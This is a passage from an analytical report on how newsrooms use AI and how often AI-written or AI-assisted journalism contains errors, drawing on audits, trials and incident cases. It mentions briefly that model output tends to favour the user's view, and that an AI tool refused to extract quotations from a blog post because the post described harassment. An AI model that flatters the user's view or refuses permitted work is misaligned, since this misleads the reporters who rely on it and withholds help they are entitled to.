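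That score, called F1, combines precision, the share of flagged words that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong words that the model flags. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either one is low. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 52% would mean that the model found about half of the wrong words and that about half of the words it flagged were false alarms. The measure is strict, because a model loses points for flagging a whole sentence to catch one wrong number, even though a proofreader checking that sentence would still find the number. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

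The other study, *To Err Is Human* (2025), tested an AI checker on scientific papers about AI. In 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. When the researchers planted 90 errors, the checker found 60% of them, including 67% of those in mathematics and 56% of those in ordinary text. If a newsroom's copy contained 50 errors and the checker worked equally well there, it would catch 30 of them and raise about six false alarms. In copy with fewer errors, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

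A checker like that is far too weak to replace a fact-checker, but it could help with the articles that no fact-checker reads. Whether it does depends on how carefully editors still read copy that software has already checked. Fact-checkers seem aware of this. The European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* summarises a study in which the fact-checkers interviewed treated AI as a supporting tool and insisted that people remain responsible for the content.

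Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses its AI tool only to search media for claims worth checking, and people decide whether those claims are true. One claim the tool found led a newspaper to correct its coverage, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers*.

### Documents too numerous to read

The most attractive examples for AI's defenders are investigations that would have been impractical without it. One is Reuters' work on the fall of the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad. Journalists in Damascus, Beirut, Cairo, London and Toronto had 20,000 pages of documents, but only as photographs, so they couldn't search them for a name or a place. At two minutes a page, one reporter would have needed about four months of full-time work to read every page once.

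A Reuters team used AI tools to turn photographs of documents into searchable text. The documents helped the reporters reveal a mass grave and the men behind it, part of a campaign to conceal atrocities under Assad. *How Reuters is using AI to help its reporting* (Roush, 2026) excerpts the Sydney lecture in which Galloni described the investigation.

This use of AI is easier to verify than most. Each search result leads back to a photograph of the page, and a reporter who knows the language can check the tool's reading against it, so a misread word reaches print only if the reporter skips that step. The greater risk is that the tool misreads a name and the search never returns that page. The team could estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of a few hundred pages and counting what the search missed. In the remarks that Roush reproduces, Galloni gives no figure for this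 and does not describe how the reporters confirmed the location of the grave. The account comes from an editor, but the method she describes is sound.

Her other example needs more caution. For a series on how President Trump and his allies took revenge on opponents, Reuters used AI to build databases of thousands of media posts. It also used AI to search Trump's speeches and orders, and his appointees' writings, for evidence of political motives behind threats and punishments. That search depends on what the tool counts as a political motive. A reporter can check every passage it finds, but it may miss passages that point to an ordinary legal reason unless someone asks for them. Because model output tends to favor the user's view, a careful team would also search for evidence against its thesis.

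### Wider coverage

In the United States, the AP helped five local newsrooms build AI tools in a programme that began in 2021. The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom* describes the tools. At El Vocero, a newspaper in Puerto Rico, a journalist used to refresh the National Hurricane Center's web page for updates every three hours, and a program now turns those updates into weather alerts. Michigan Radio improved an app that transcribes city council meetings and alerts reporters when a chosen word comes up, so a reporter can follow more councils than they could attend.

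The Brainerd Dispatch in Minnesota got a tool that writes short items from police logs. It leaves out names, race and ethnicity to avoid shaming people who have not been convicted. Police agencies used so many different formats that the developers limited the tool to three of them. An item drawn only from a police log gives only the police account, so expanding coverage this way can add to the reliance on official sources that critics complain about.

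Two researchers, Nadja Schaetz and Anna Schjøtt, watched dozens of the programme's online meetings in 2023. Participants said AI had freed time for original journalism, but some newsrooms doubted the tools would save much time, because people still had to oversee them. Aimee Rinehart, who helped run the programme, agreed that the tools saved reporters some time, but said the general promise that AI gives journalists more time for journalism "hasn't really been proven".

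The AP's own estimates of the time it saved through automation vary. Patterson said that automation had freed about 20% of the time staff spent producing earnings reports. Nieman Reports gives Ferrara's estimate as 20% of the whole business desk's time, a much larger claim. The AP did point to a result: a reporter investigated poorly regulated stem cell clinics and visited some of them. Quinn makes a similar argument about extra reporting time in Cleveland.

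Automated stories can be checked carefully even at large scale. According to Nieman Lab, RADAR, a British service that produces automated local stories from data, has one journalist read a sample of the stories, another trace claims back to the original data, and an editor check the template's logic for errors and omissions.

Reuters makes the biggest claims about reach. In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Mahesh Ramachandran, its chief technology officer, says that AI earnings summaries have added more than 3,600 companies to its coverage since July 2025. He adds that more than 100 Reuters translators use an AI tool to improve machine translations in seven languages, including Korean and Portuguese, and that the agency produces video with AI voices in Spanish and Portuguese. These figures are the company's own, and they measure output rather than accuracy. They also show that automated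 coverage grows most easily where data is tidy and customers will pay. Listed companies have to publish their accounts, for example, while a badly run care home may publish nothing that a program could use.

AI can also help a newsroom see whom it covers. An LLM could go through a year of stories, list everyone quoted and sort them into officials, business people, experts and residents. Few newsrooms have the resources to do this by hand. THE CITY, a news site in New York, has built an AI tool to audit its own coverage. Such a count would be fairly reliable for job titles, which usually appear in the text. It would be much less reliable for ethnicity or sex, which a tool might have to guess from a name, so editors would need to check a sample. The count would broaden coverage only if editors then assigned stories differently.

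### Real newsrooms as the standard

Defenders say critics hold AI to a standard that decades of accuracy surveys show newspapers have never met. Tom Kent, the AP's standards editor when it began automating earnings stories, said sorting figures under stress had been "a prescription for mistakes" for human reporters too. Human reporters also had slants and favourite sources. Shomrim, an Israeli investigative newsroom, is testing a tool that checks journalists' articles for more than 30 patterns of weak or distorted reporting, according to JournalismAI's *Shomrim’s AI tool flags subtle news distortions*. Some defenders also hope AI editing will soften partisan wording.

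Comparing AI with real newsrooms is right, and it should change how people read alarming figures about AI. But the comparison requires the same measure for both, and the AP and Reuters have not provided one. Someone would have to repeat Maier's survey with a newsroom's AI-assisted and ordinary stories.

The case for AI also depends on what its coverage is compared with. Without automation, a small company that the AP had stopped covering would have had no story, and a short report with a small risk of error is probably better than none. But AI coverage of a city council meeting that a reporter used to attend should be compared with the work of that reporter, who could have asked questions.

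Critics also reply that automated errors could do more harm than human ones even at the same error rate, because a faulty rule or model can repeat a mistake in every story it affects, while a careless reporter gets one company's results wrong. Wordsmith would have misread any other company's share split in the same way if the data had left it out. But an editor who finds such a fault can sometimes prevent all the later errors at once, which is much harder when many tired reporters are making separate mistakes.

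## Errors in published stories written with AI

Defenders of AI say its errors should be compared with those of ordinary newspapers, counted in the same way. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a count in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran a summer's worth of American newspaper articles through an AI detector, then checked 200 of them by hand. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the 100 articles that the detector attributed to AI, and in 5 of the 100 that it attributed to people.

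This is the best support so far for the critics' claim that AI errors reach readers more often than human ones. Its strength depends on the detector's accuracy, the checkers' methods and any other differences between the two groups of articles.

### How much of the news AI writes

Russell and colleagues started with 6,175 newspaper web addresses and kept the 1,528 sites that worked and had an active RSS feed, an automatic list of new articles. Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they checked each feed about twice a week, took up to 50 recent articles each time and collected 186,507 in total. They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores a text segment by segment and labels the whole as human-written, mixed or AI-generated. A mixed label means that some passages resemble a person's writing and others a machine's, but it is not possible to tell from the label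 whether a reporter let a chatbot write the opening or only asked it to tidy a few sentences.

Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or about one in eleven altogether. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites an estimate that 35% of new English-language pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, so newspapers seem to use AI much less than the rest of the web.

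Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles as AI-generated or mixed at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000, against 9.3% at smaller ones. When Russell and colleagues counted each newspaper once, the smaller ones had an average flagged share of 8.5% but a median of only 2.9%, because a minority of heavy users pulled the average up. A test that compares the newspapers' ranks instead of their averages found no significant difference between large and small. The comparison included only 24 large newspapers, and most of the circulation figures date from around 2019.

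The rate varied a good deal by owner. It was above 15% at two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst. It also varied by subject, at 27.7% for weather, 16.1% for science and technology, 11.7% for health, 5.2% for crime and 4.3% for war and conflict. At Advance Publications, which owns cleveland.com, Pangram flagged 81% of weather stories, and the company discloses that it uses AI for them.

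Pangram flagged 8% of English articles for AI use and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. To test whether machine translation could explain the gap, Russell and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the translations through Pangram. The AI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.13 on average. This suggests that translation, at least with this one model, is more likely to hide AI writing than to make human writing look like AI. The gap may instead exist because bilingual newsrooms with few staff use AI more.

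The pattern is different at the large national papers. Russell and colleagues collected 44,803 opinion pieces published since August 2022 by The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of the three papers' opinion pieces, against 0.7% of their other articles. Guest writers accounted for most of the flagged opinion pieces. Politicians, executives and scientists were the heaviest users, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Across opinion and other articles, about 86% of those flagged at these papers were mixed. The hand check for errors left out mixed articles, so it provides very little evidence about accuracy at these papers.

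The audit is more than a year old. In June 2026 the researchers added articles published up to 12 June and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, according to the project's log, AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025). The entry covers detection and topics but includes no new check for errors.

### How far to trust the detector

A detector's label is a measurement, and measurements have errors. Researchers can correct an overall share if they know how often the detector is wrong, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes a study that did this with Pangram's labels on scientific papers. The usual formula is:

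true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Russell and colleagues offer a good estimate of Pangram's specificity, the share of human texts that the detector correctly clears. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, so it cleared 99.9%. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the sensitivity of a later version, Pangram 4.1, meaning the share of AI texts that it catches. It caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts in 24 collections and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people.

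Correcting for those two values raises the estimated share of fully AI-generated articles from 5.2% to 5.3%. If the older version detected only three-quarters of AI texts, the true share would be 6.9%. False alarms therefore cannot explain the audit's 5.2% figure, which is more likely to be too low than too high.

The label on a single article is less certain. Russell and colleagues ran 1,000 articles, half labelled human and half AI by Pangram, through a rival detector, GPTZero. It gave the same label to 490 of the 500 human articles but only 392 of the 500 AI ones. A second detector might have put about a fifth of the AI articles in the hand check in the other group.

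The audit also has a conflict of interest. Four of its authors work at Pangram, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, and Pangram sells AI detection, so it gains when undisclosed AI text looks common and unreliable. Desai and colleagues are not independent either, since their paper shares several authors with the audit, including one from Pangram. The check on old opinion pieces is more reassuring, because the publication dates show whether AI could have written them, no matter who runs the test.

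Even a perfect detector would show only that a text was written with AI, not whether the newsroom wrote it. If a newspaper prints a press release that a PR office drafted with AI, Pangram flags the article even though no journalist used AI. In a human-labelled article from the Calexico Chronicle in California, Russell and colleagues found a quotation about school grounds that seemed to be AI-written. The reporter had probably received it that way.

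### Who tells the reader

Readers rarely learn that AI helped write an article. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy that the researchers could find, 12 had a policy allowing AI under conditions, and two banned it. The two with bans, the New York Post and the student paper The Michigan Daily, had still published a flagged article each.

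A missing disclosure doesn't always mean an outlet broke a promise. Some of the flagged articles mixed human and AI writing, and few editors would want a notice on every story in which a reporter used AI to fix the grammar. But without a disclosure, readers can't tell whether AI fixed the grammar or wrote the whole story.

Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters, nine of them veterans, who had each published at least three flagged articles that summer. Among the 20,132 articles they collected by these reporters, the flagged share was zero before ChatGPT, 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. For the most prolific reporter, it was 90% in 2025. None of the ten told readers about using AI. The researchers emailed those with public addresses and received no reply. Because the ten were chosen for having several flagged articles, their rates don't represent reporters in general.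 Pangram flagged none of their articles from before ChatGPT, which shows that it did not mistake their personal styles for AI.

Opinion editors have begun to disagree publicly about how much contributors may use AI. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense a longer draft, which the paper's code forbids. Less than two weeks later The Wall Street Journal stood by an article that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said what counted was whether the argument was the author's own. Both cases appear in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI scandals kept by the trade publication Press Gazette.

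### The hand check

The error rates of 41% and 5% look different once they are applied to everything a reader might see. Out of every 1,000 articles in the audit:

| Pangram's label | Articles | Share with a hallucinated claim | Articles with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 52 | 41% | about 21 |
| Mixed | 39 | not checked | unknown |
| Human-written | 909 | 5% | about 45 |

In the summer of 2025, a reader was about twice as likely to come across a false claim in an article labelled human-written as in one labelled fully AI-generated, because there were so many more human-labelled articles. But articles labelled fully AI-generated made up 5% of the total and about a third of those with a known false claim. They added 21 flawed articles per 1,000 articles overall, and would have added two or three if they had been as accurate as the rest. So, leaving aside articles labelled as mixed,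 AI could be responsible for at most about 19 extra flawed articles per 1,000.

These figures are rough because each group has only 100 articles. The true rate for human-labelled articles could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, so the 45 in the table could be 20 or 100. The gap between the groups is almost certainly not due to chance.

It is harder to tell what the checkers counted, because Russell and colleagues describe the check in only a few lines and four examples in the appendix. They do not explain there how they chose the 200 articles, whether the checkers knew each article's label, or how the checkers treated claims they could neither confirm nor refute. If the checkers knew the labels, they may have expected hallucinations in AI articles, looked harder for them, and found more. Russell and colleagues were more careful when they tested their method of sorting articles by topic.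 Two of them labelled 100 articles separately and reported how often they agreed.

The paper is also inconsistent about how broad the check was. In the main text, Russell and colleagues list invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events as typical errors. In the section on limitations, they write that beyond studying whether quotations were authentic they did no large-scale evaluation of the AI articles' factuality. The four examples suggest that the checkers did look at more than quotations, at least some of the time:

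- An article in the Santa Fe Reporter gave 2030 as the year in which a federal programme would expire, when the year was 2027.
- The LA Sentinel printed that 52% of adult women in the United States were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The figure is 19%. The article also referred to "former President Trump" in 2025, when he was in office.
- The Suncoast News quoted a Florida official at a public meeting, but most of the quotations in the article do not appear in the transcript. Many are close to things people said there.
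- The Advocate-Messenger, in an article on its own history, wrote that it came out in print five days a week. It comes out twice a week.

Two of these errors look like the work of a language model. A model that learned mostly from text written while Trump was out of office will tend to call him a former president, and an LLM that reproduces the gist of a transcript instead of its exact words will produce quotations that are slightly wrong. The mistake about the printing schedule is better evidence of poor editing. Anyone who worked at the paper could have caught it, so nobody read the article closely, if at all. The Medicaid figure is less clearly a model's error. The sentence begins "We know that", which sounds like someone speaking, and if an official said it, a human reporter could have copied it down just as faithfully.

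### What else might explain the gap

Maier's survey found factual errors in 48% of ordinary newspaper stories, and the audit found them in 5%. The two studies checked stories differently; newspapers have not become ten times more accurate while losing staff. Maier asked people named in the stories, who know whether a reporter misrepresented their words or got their job wrong. A checker working from public records can catch a false expiry date but can't tell that a shop owner never said what the paper quoted. Human-written local news contains many facts from private conversations, while AI drafts are more often put together from documents and web pages. Some of the gap in error rates between AI and human-written articles may therefore exist because errors in AI articles are easier to look up.

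Topic and resources could matter too. Pangram flagged a much higher share of health and science articles than of crime articles, and a science story full of figures contains more claims that a checker could find wrong than an event notice does. A newspaper with two reporters and no copy editor might both rely on AI and print more mistakes, but it would have made those mistakes without AI.

Paper size alone does not explain a gap this wide, however. Three-quarters of the articles whose paper had a known circulation came from papers that sold fewer than about 50,000 copies, so unless the researchers chose an unusual sample, most of the human-labelled articles also came from small newsrooms. For limited resources to explain the whole difference, the minority of small papers that rely on AI would have to make eight times as many errors as other small papers for reasons unrelated to AI.

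Detector error doesn't help the defenders much either. If Pangram mislabelled some human and AI articles at random, the two groups would look more alike, and the true gap would be wider than the measured one. Mislabelling could create a false gap only if Pangram tended to flag error-prone human writing, such as hurried rewrites of press releases, as AI.

AI drafting probably causes part of the difference, but how much is unknown. A better comparison than the one Russell and colleagues made would be between each of the ten reporters' flagged articles and that reporter's earlier ones on similar subjects for the same paper. This would control for most of the other explanations.

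### Fewer names, more words

Another audit, *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 40,000 articles published between 2020 and late 2024. The articles were opinion pieces from 25 major, local and college news organisations and a larger set from local newspapers, radio and television. An article counted as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors agreed. After ChatGPT appeared, AI-generated opinion pieces became about ten times as common at local newspapers and nearly nine times as common at college papers, with the smallest rise at major outlets. Within AI-flagged articles, the first 40% of sentences were the most likely to be AI-written and the last 20% were the least likely, so writers seem to use AI to start articles and then write the endings themselves.

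Some of the flagged broadcast and radio items were weather forecasts and subscription notices that software had filled in from templates. Some weather stories in the newspaper audit may also have been produced this way.

Ansari and colleagues then compared about 600 passages that GPTZero had most confidently labelled as AI or human. They conclude that AI writing has a richer vocabulary, is slightly easier to read, and is a little less formal. The vocabulary finding is doubtful. It rests on Brunet's index, which was 65.7 for the human passages and 75.9 for the AI passages, and in the usual form of that index a higher number means a poorer vocabulary. Readability differed little, at 41.1 for the human passages and 43.3 for the AI passages on a scale where 100 is very easy.

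They also report that AI passages contain more adjectives, adverbs and other modifiers. But modifiers, nouns, punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" all increased by 23% or 24%, which suggests that the AI passages were simply longer. References to people, nationalities and groups, however, fell from 6.6 a passage to 5.3, which is about a third fewer for the same amount of text.

Russell and colleagues noticed the same vagueness in articles by the ten reporters they studied. An older, human-written article on California's Salton Sea named the water manager who had given the news and included the date of the meeting. The AI-labelled one, by the same reporter, described a "comprehensive initiative" to reverse decades of damage. GPTZero had picked the passages that Ansari and colleagues compared, so those passages may be vague partly because the detector treats vagueness as a sign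 of AI. If AI copy really is vaguer, error counts make it look better than it is, because it contains fewer names and other details that could be wrong.

### Three errors and how they got through

Press Gazette's list had grown to dozens of entries by October 2026, and new cases keep appearing. That month the Washington Sun removed or updated several articles after improper use of AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026). Nobody knows how many AI-assisted stories the same outlets published without problems, and people are more likely to catch a mistake in a famous newspaper than in a weekly. Several entries, including the Hausmann and Druckenmiller columns, involve broken rules or hidden AI use but no known factual error. The list is therefore more useful for showing how false statements get past a newsroom than for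 estimating how often AI use leads to errors.

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times published a fabricated quotation from Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative opposition, about members of parliament who had switched parties. In the quotation, attributed to a speech in March, he called them turncoats and told them to resign that night and fight by-elections. The article ran on page A7, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, did not check it against the speech. Poilievre had said, in April, that voters should be able to petition to remove a member who changes party, so the article misstated the remedy he proposed as well as his words.

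A reader, rather than an editor, was apparently the first to question the quotation, the day after publication. According to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, she had searched Poilievre's March speeches, could not find the words and wrote to the bureau chief on Bluesky. The Times corrected the article on 1 May.

A senior reporter who covered AI at the technology site Ars Technica was working while ill on a story about a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. He tried to use an experimental AI tool to pull exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post into his notes, but the tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and during that exchange a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in his notes as a quotation. He did not check his notes against the post before writing the story. Ars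 Technica fired him in March 2026 and now forbids using AI to extract or summarise material that a story attributes to a named person.

A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article. The language model made up the experts' comments, whereas an older template system would have printed a blank or stopped. Berlingske later cut a seven-paragraph section, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist.

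In all three cases, the AI made the error while handling source material, before or apart from the writing of the story. If a reporter writes every sentence herself but includes a false quotation from an AI tool, Pangram will most likely label the article human-written, and the audit will attribute the error to human writing. This may have happened with some of the 5 flawed articles in the human-labelled group.

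Other errors came from outside the newsroom. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a summer reading list that included nonexistent books. A freelancer had made it with AI for King Features, a company that sells ready-made pages to newspapers, and the Sun-Times published it without its own editors reviewing it.

### Counting corrections

Most errors in ordinary stories never get a published correction, and errors in AI-assisted stories can go uncorrected too. In April 2026 The Sacramento Bee used an AI repackaging tool from its owner, McClatchy, to produce an article on sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the accounts of different women, and the reporters who had written the original story missed the error when they reviewed the new version. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that when someone noticed,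 the newspaper removed the line without publishing a correction. A McClatchy executive said an editor had found it unclear which anonymous witness the statement came from.

CNET, a technology news site, is the one well-known case in which the total number of AI-drafted stories is known. From November 2022, its personal finance team published 77 short financial explainers that an in-house AI tool had drafted. Editors wrote the outlines and edited the drafts. After outsiders found mistakes, CNET reviewed all 77 and corrected 41 (53%). Its editor-in-chief said a small number needed substantial correction, while others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, reports CNET's assurances at the time that a human editor had checked every article.

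CNET's 53% is close to the share of ordinary stories in which Maier's sources found a factual mistake, but the two figures are hardly comparable. CNET's own editors did the checking, counted vague wording as an error, and were under pressure to find everything. They did not re-check 77 explainers written by people without AI, the obvious control. The tool is also older than every model that newsrooms use now.

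CNET could audit its whole trial because there were only 77 stories, but that kind of review gets harder as output grows. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that one reporter using AI now produces most of what the business site publishes, writing more than 50 stories a day, which in two days would exceed the whole CNET trial.

### A trial with readers

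*AI in the Newsroom* (Brottrager et al., 2025), a trial registration, describes a randomised experiment now under way at a large regional newspaper. The design avoids most of the problems with comparing AI-labelled and human-labelled articles. For each of at least ten stories, the newspaper prepares three versions from the same scientific sources: one by a journalist, one by an LLM and one by the two together. All three go through the same editorial process. A computer assigns each reader to a version at random, so the topic, the outlet and the kind of reader are the same in every group.

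The trial also tests headlines separately from articles, so the researchers can tell whether people click less on an AI headline or read less of an AI article. Some visitors to the newspaper's site see an AI article under a human headline, while others see one under an AI headline. Readers who arrive from elsewhere always get the human headline. The researchers expect readers to be shown an article about 232,700 times and to open one about 53,540 times, which should be enough to detect a change of 2% to 3% in reading time or about 10% in clicks. The trial began in September 2025 and is due to run until August 2027.

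The trial measures attention, so an AI version could get more clicks and longer reading times even if it contained many errors. Its stories are also based on published science, so the trial leaves out interviews, council meetings and other work reporters do to find facts.

The three versions would still suit an accuracy test, because a scientist could check each against the same paper without knowing who wrote it. But ten stories would be too few. If the error rates were 41% and 5%, as in the newspaper audit, a checker would expect about four flawed AI articles and perhaps one flawed human article, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. A reliable comparison would need around a hundred stories, each with an AI version and a human version.

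## What AI summaries get wrong and leave out

A summary of a published article is much easier to check than a news story. Checking a story usually means finding records or calling the people the reporter spoke to, but anyone can compare a summary with the article and count the differences. The same is true of podcast scripts and plain-language versions that newsrooms make from finished stories. This comparison only shows whether a summary is faithful to the article, so a summary that repeats a mistake in the article will pass.

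Suppose an article reports that a council voted to close a library in June unless a charity takes it over. A summary that gives the date as July contradicts the article. A summary that says residents were furious, when the article mentions no residents, makes an unsupported addition, which may or may not be true. A summary that says only that the council voted to close the library in June omits the condition, so a reader who might have helped the charity will think the matter is settled.

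An editor can find contradictions and additions by checking each sentence of the summary against the article. This doesn't reveal omissions, because there is no sentence to check. Every summary also leaves out most of its article, so someone has to decide which details are essential, and editors will disagree about some of them. Error counts therefore often ignore omissions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that 2.5% of the sentences in an average summary contradicted the article and 14.7% contained something the article did not confirm, but these figures don't include omissions.

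Some AI summaries that contradict their articles do reach readers. Bloomberg, the financial news company, began putting AI-written bullet points on its articles in January 2025 and had to correct at least three dozen of them by the end of March, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary incorrectly described the United Steelworkers union as opposed to a mill owner's plans (The Washington Times, 2025).

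Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its standards and that journalists could remove any that did not. The 99% figure is plausible for a large publisher, since three dozen corrections would be 1% of 3,600 summaries. But if Bloomberg calculated it by counting withdrawn summaries, it leaves out any faults that nobody noticed.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post got much worse results from a more ambitious product. In December 2025 it added Your Personal Podcast to its mobile app, a tool that turns the paper's reporting into a script for AI hosts. Listeners choose the topics, the length and the hosts.

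Before the podcasts launched, testers rated the scripts as publishable or not. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% failed, according to an internal review obtained by Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, because the company wanted as full a list of problems as possible. The review concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to improve the scripts much without adding risk. The product team still recommended releasing the podcasts, with a label warning of possible errors, and said it would work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

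A tool can get nearly every sentence right and still produce many scripts that a newspaper would refuse to print, because one serious fault is enough to fail a whole script. If a script had 50 sentences, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of containing such a fault, about 72% of scripts would fail. The cautious grading will also have failed some scripts that an editor would have passed. Applying the same rule to scripts written by the paper's own audio producers would have shown how many.

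Some of the faults were serious, however. Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours of the launch, staff had noticed mispronounced words and invented and misattributed quotations. The tool also added commentary, for instance by presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Such unsupported additions are particularly harmful because they make the Post appear to take sides. Karen Pensiero, the paper's head of standards, told colleagues that the errors had been "frustrating for all of us", and one editor wrote that the paper should pull the tool immediately.

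The Washington Post kept its AI podcast. A spokesperson said digital products go through a beta stage and launch fully only if they prove successful with customers, and that the podcast was labeled as a beta. The paper repeated this after more staff protested, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product, called the podcast "an experimental product in a lot of ways".

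That defence works for faults that users can see, such as a button that does nothing. Listeners can't hear that a quotation is invented, and a general warning doesn't tell them which sentence to doubt. The Post also had a review that found the easiest remedy, changing the prompt, was no longer helping. The strict grading is a better defence, because it means 68% to 84% overstates the share of scripts with a serious error, but nobody has published the true share.

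### What survives when a newsroom adapts a story

The Post's pass-or-fail test cannot show how often a script was accurate but incomplete. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, measured this directly. They took 12 published articles, four each from Germany, Australia and China, half of them national and half local. Four AI models rewrote every article in its original language for five audiences:

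- people aged 16 to 24 who get their news mainly from social media
- radio listeners aged 65 and over
- readers with an intermediate command of the language
- people in a small town
- specialists in the subject.

Each model did this twice, once with a plain instruction to adapt the article and once with an instruction to change only the form and keep the facts, attributions, degree of certainty and balance between positions the same. This produced 480 versions, each 120 to 180 words long in English and German or 250 to 350 characters in Chinese.

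To find out what the versions left out, Yu and colleagues had a model split the 12 articles into 342 pieces of information. A researcher marked the pieces a reader would need to understand each report, then agreed with a journalist on a final list of 31, two to four per article. Software then judged which of the 31 details each version contained. People checked 103 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 91%.

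None of the omissions changed an article's main idea, but the models kept only about 71% to 80% of the essential details on average. Instructing them to preserve meaning raised that share by 3 to 9 percentage points.

| Model | Essential details kept, plain instruction | Essential details kept, told to preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2% | 82.1% |
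| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The 150-word limit probably doesn't explain these omissions, because the articles averaged fewer than three essential details each, which would easily fit. More likely, the models treated as background some details that the researcher and the journalist thought readers needed.

For example, when DeepSeek adapted a German article about converting empty buildings into affordable housing, its version for young readers explained the aims of the policy but left out that safety requirements would stay in force. Its version for readers with intermediate German included this. Someone who read only the version for young readers might reasonably have worried that the government was relaxing safety rules to get flats built.

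Yu and colleagues used a measure called Jaccard distance to compare what different audiences were told. It is the share of details that only one of two versions keeps, out of all the details that either keeps:

distance = 1 − (details in both versions ÷ details in at least one version)

If one version keeps details A, B and C and another keeps B, C and D, they share two of four details, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Two versions that keep the same details have a distance of 0, and two with no details in common have a distance of 1. The average distance between versions of the same article ranged from 0.21 for DeepSeek to 0.29 for Qwen. For comparison, if one version keeps all three essential details of an article and another keeps two, the distance is 0.33.

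Two versions can have a low distance and both be incomplete. If both leave out the safety rule and are otherwise the same, the distance is 0, but neither group of readers learns the rule.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the audience. Yu and colleagues generated only one version for each combination of model, article, audience and instruction, and a second version for the same audience might have differed almost as much. The pair of audiences with the largest gap also varied by model, with young and small-town readers furthest apart for Qwen, and intermediate readers and specialists furthest apart for Gemini. If the models had been dropping whatever each audience needed least, we would expect more similar results across models.

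The percentages are rough because they are based on only 31 details from 12 articles, and other editors would have chosen somewhat different details. No journalist adapted the same articles to the same length for comparison, and people leave things out too, as the sources in Maier's survey reported. The experiment is good evidence that AI adaptations lose important details, but not that they lose more than a hurried editor's would.

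It does suggest that editors could catch omissions by listing the three or four details that every version of an article must contain. One media worker told Yu and colleagues about making ten short versions of an article and checking them for factual accuracy, but the version without the safety rule would pass that check. An editor with a list could check all ten versions against it in a few minutes.

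### Short and long summaries of meetings

Reporters also use AI to summarise material that nobody has yet turned into a story. For CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), New York University journalism professor Hilke Schellmann and her team tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro on transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland, Ohio; and Long Beach, New York.

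For each meeting, the team used three prompts for a short summary of about 200 words and three for a long one of about 500. The prompts ranged from a one-line request to a list of questions about who spoke and what the meeting approved. Because chatbots can answer the same prompt differently, the team ran each one five times in every tool, producing 120 AI summaries per meeting. The team compared these with summaries its own members had written.

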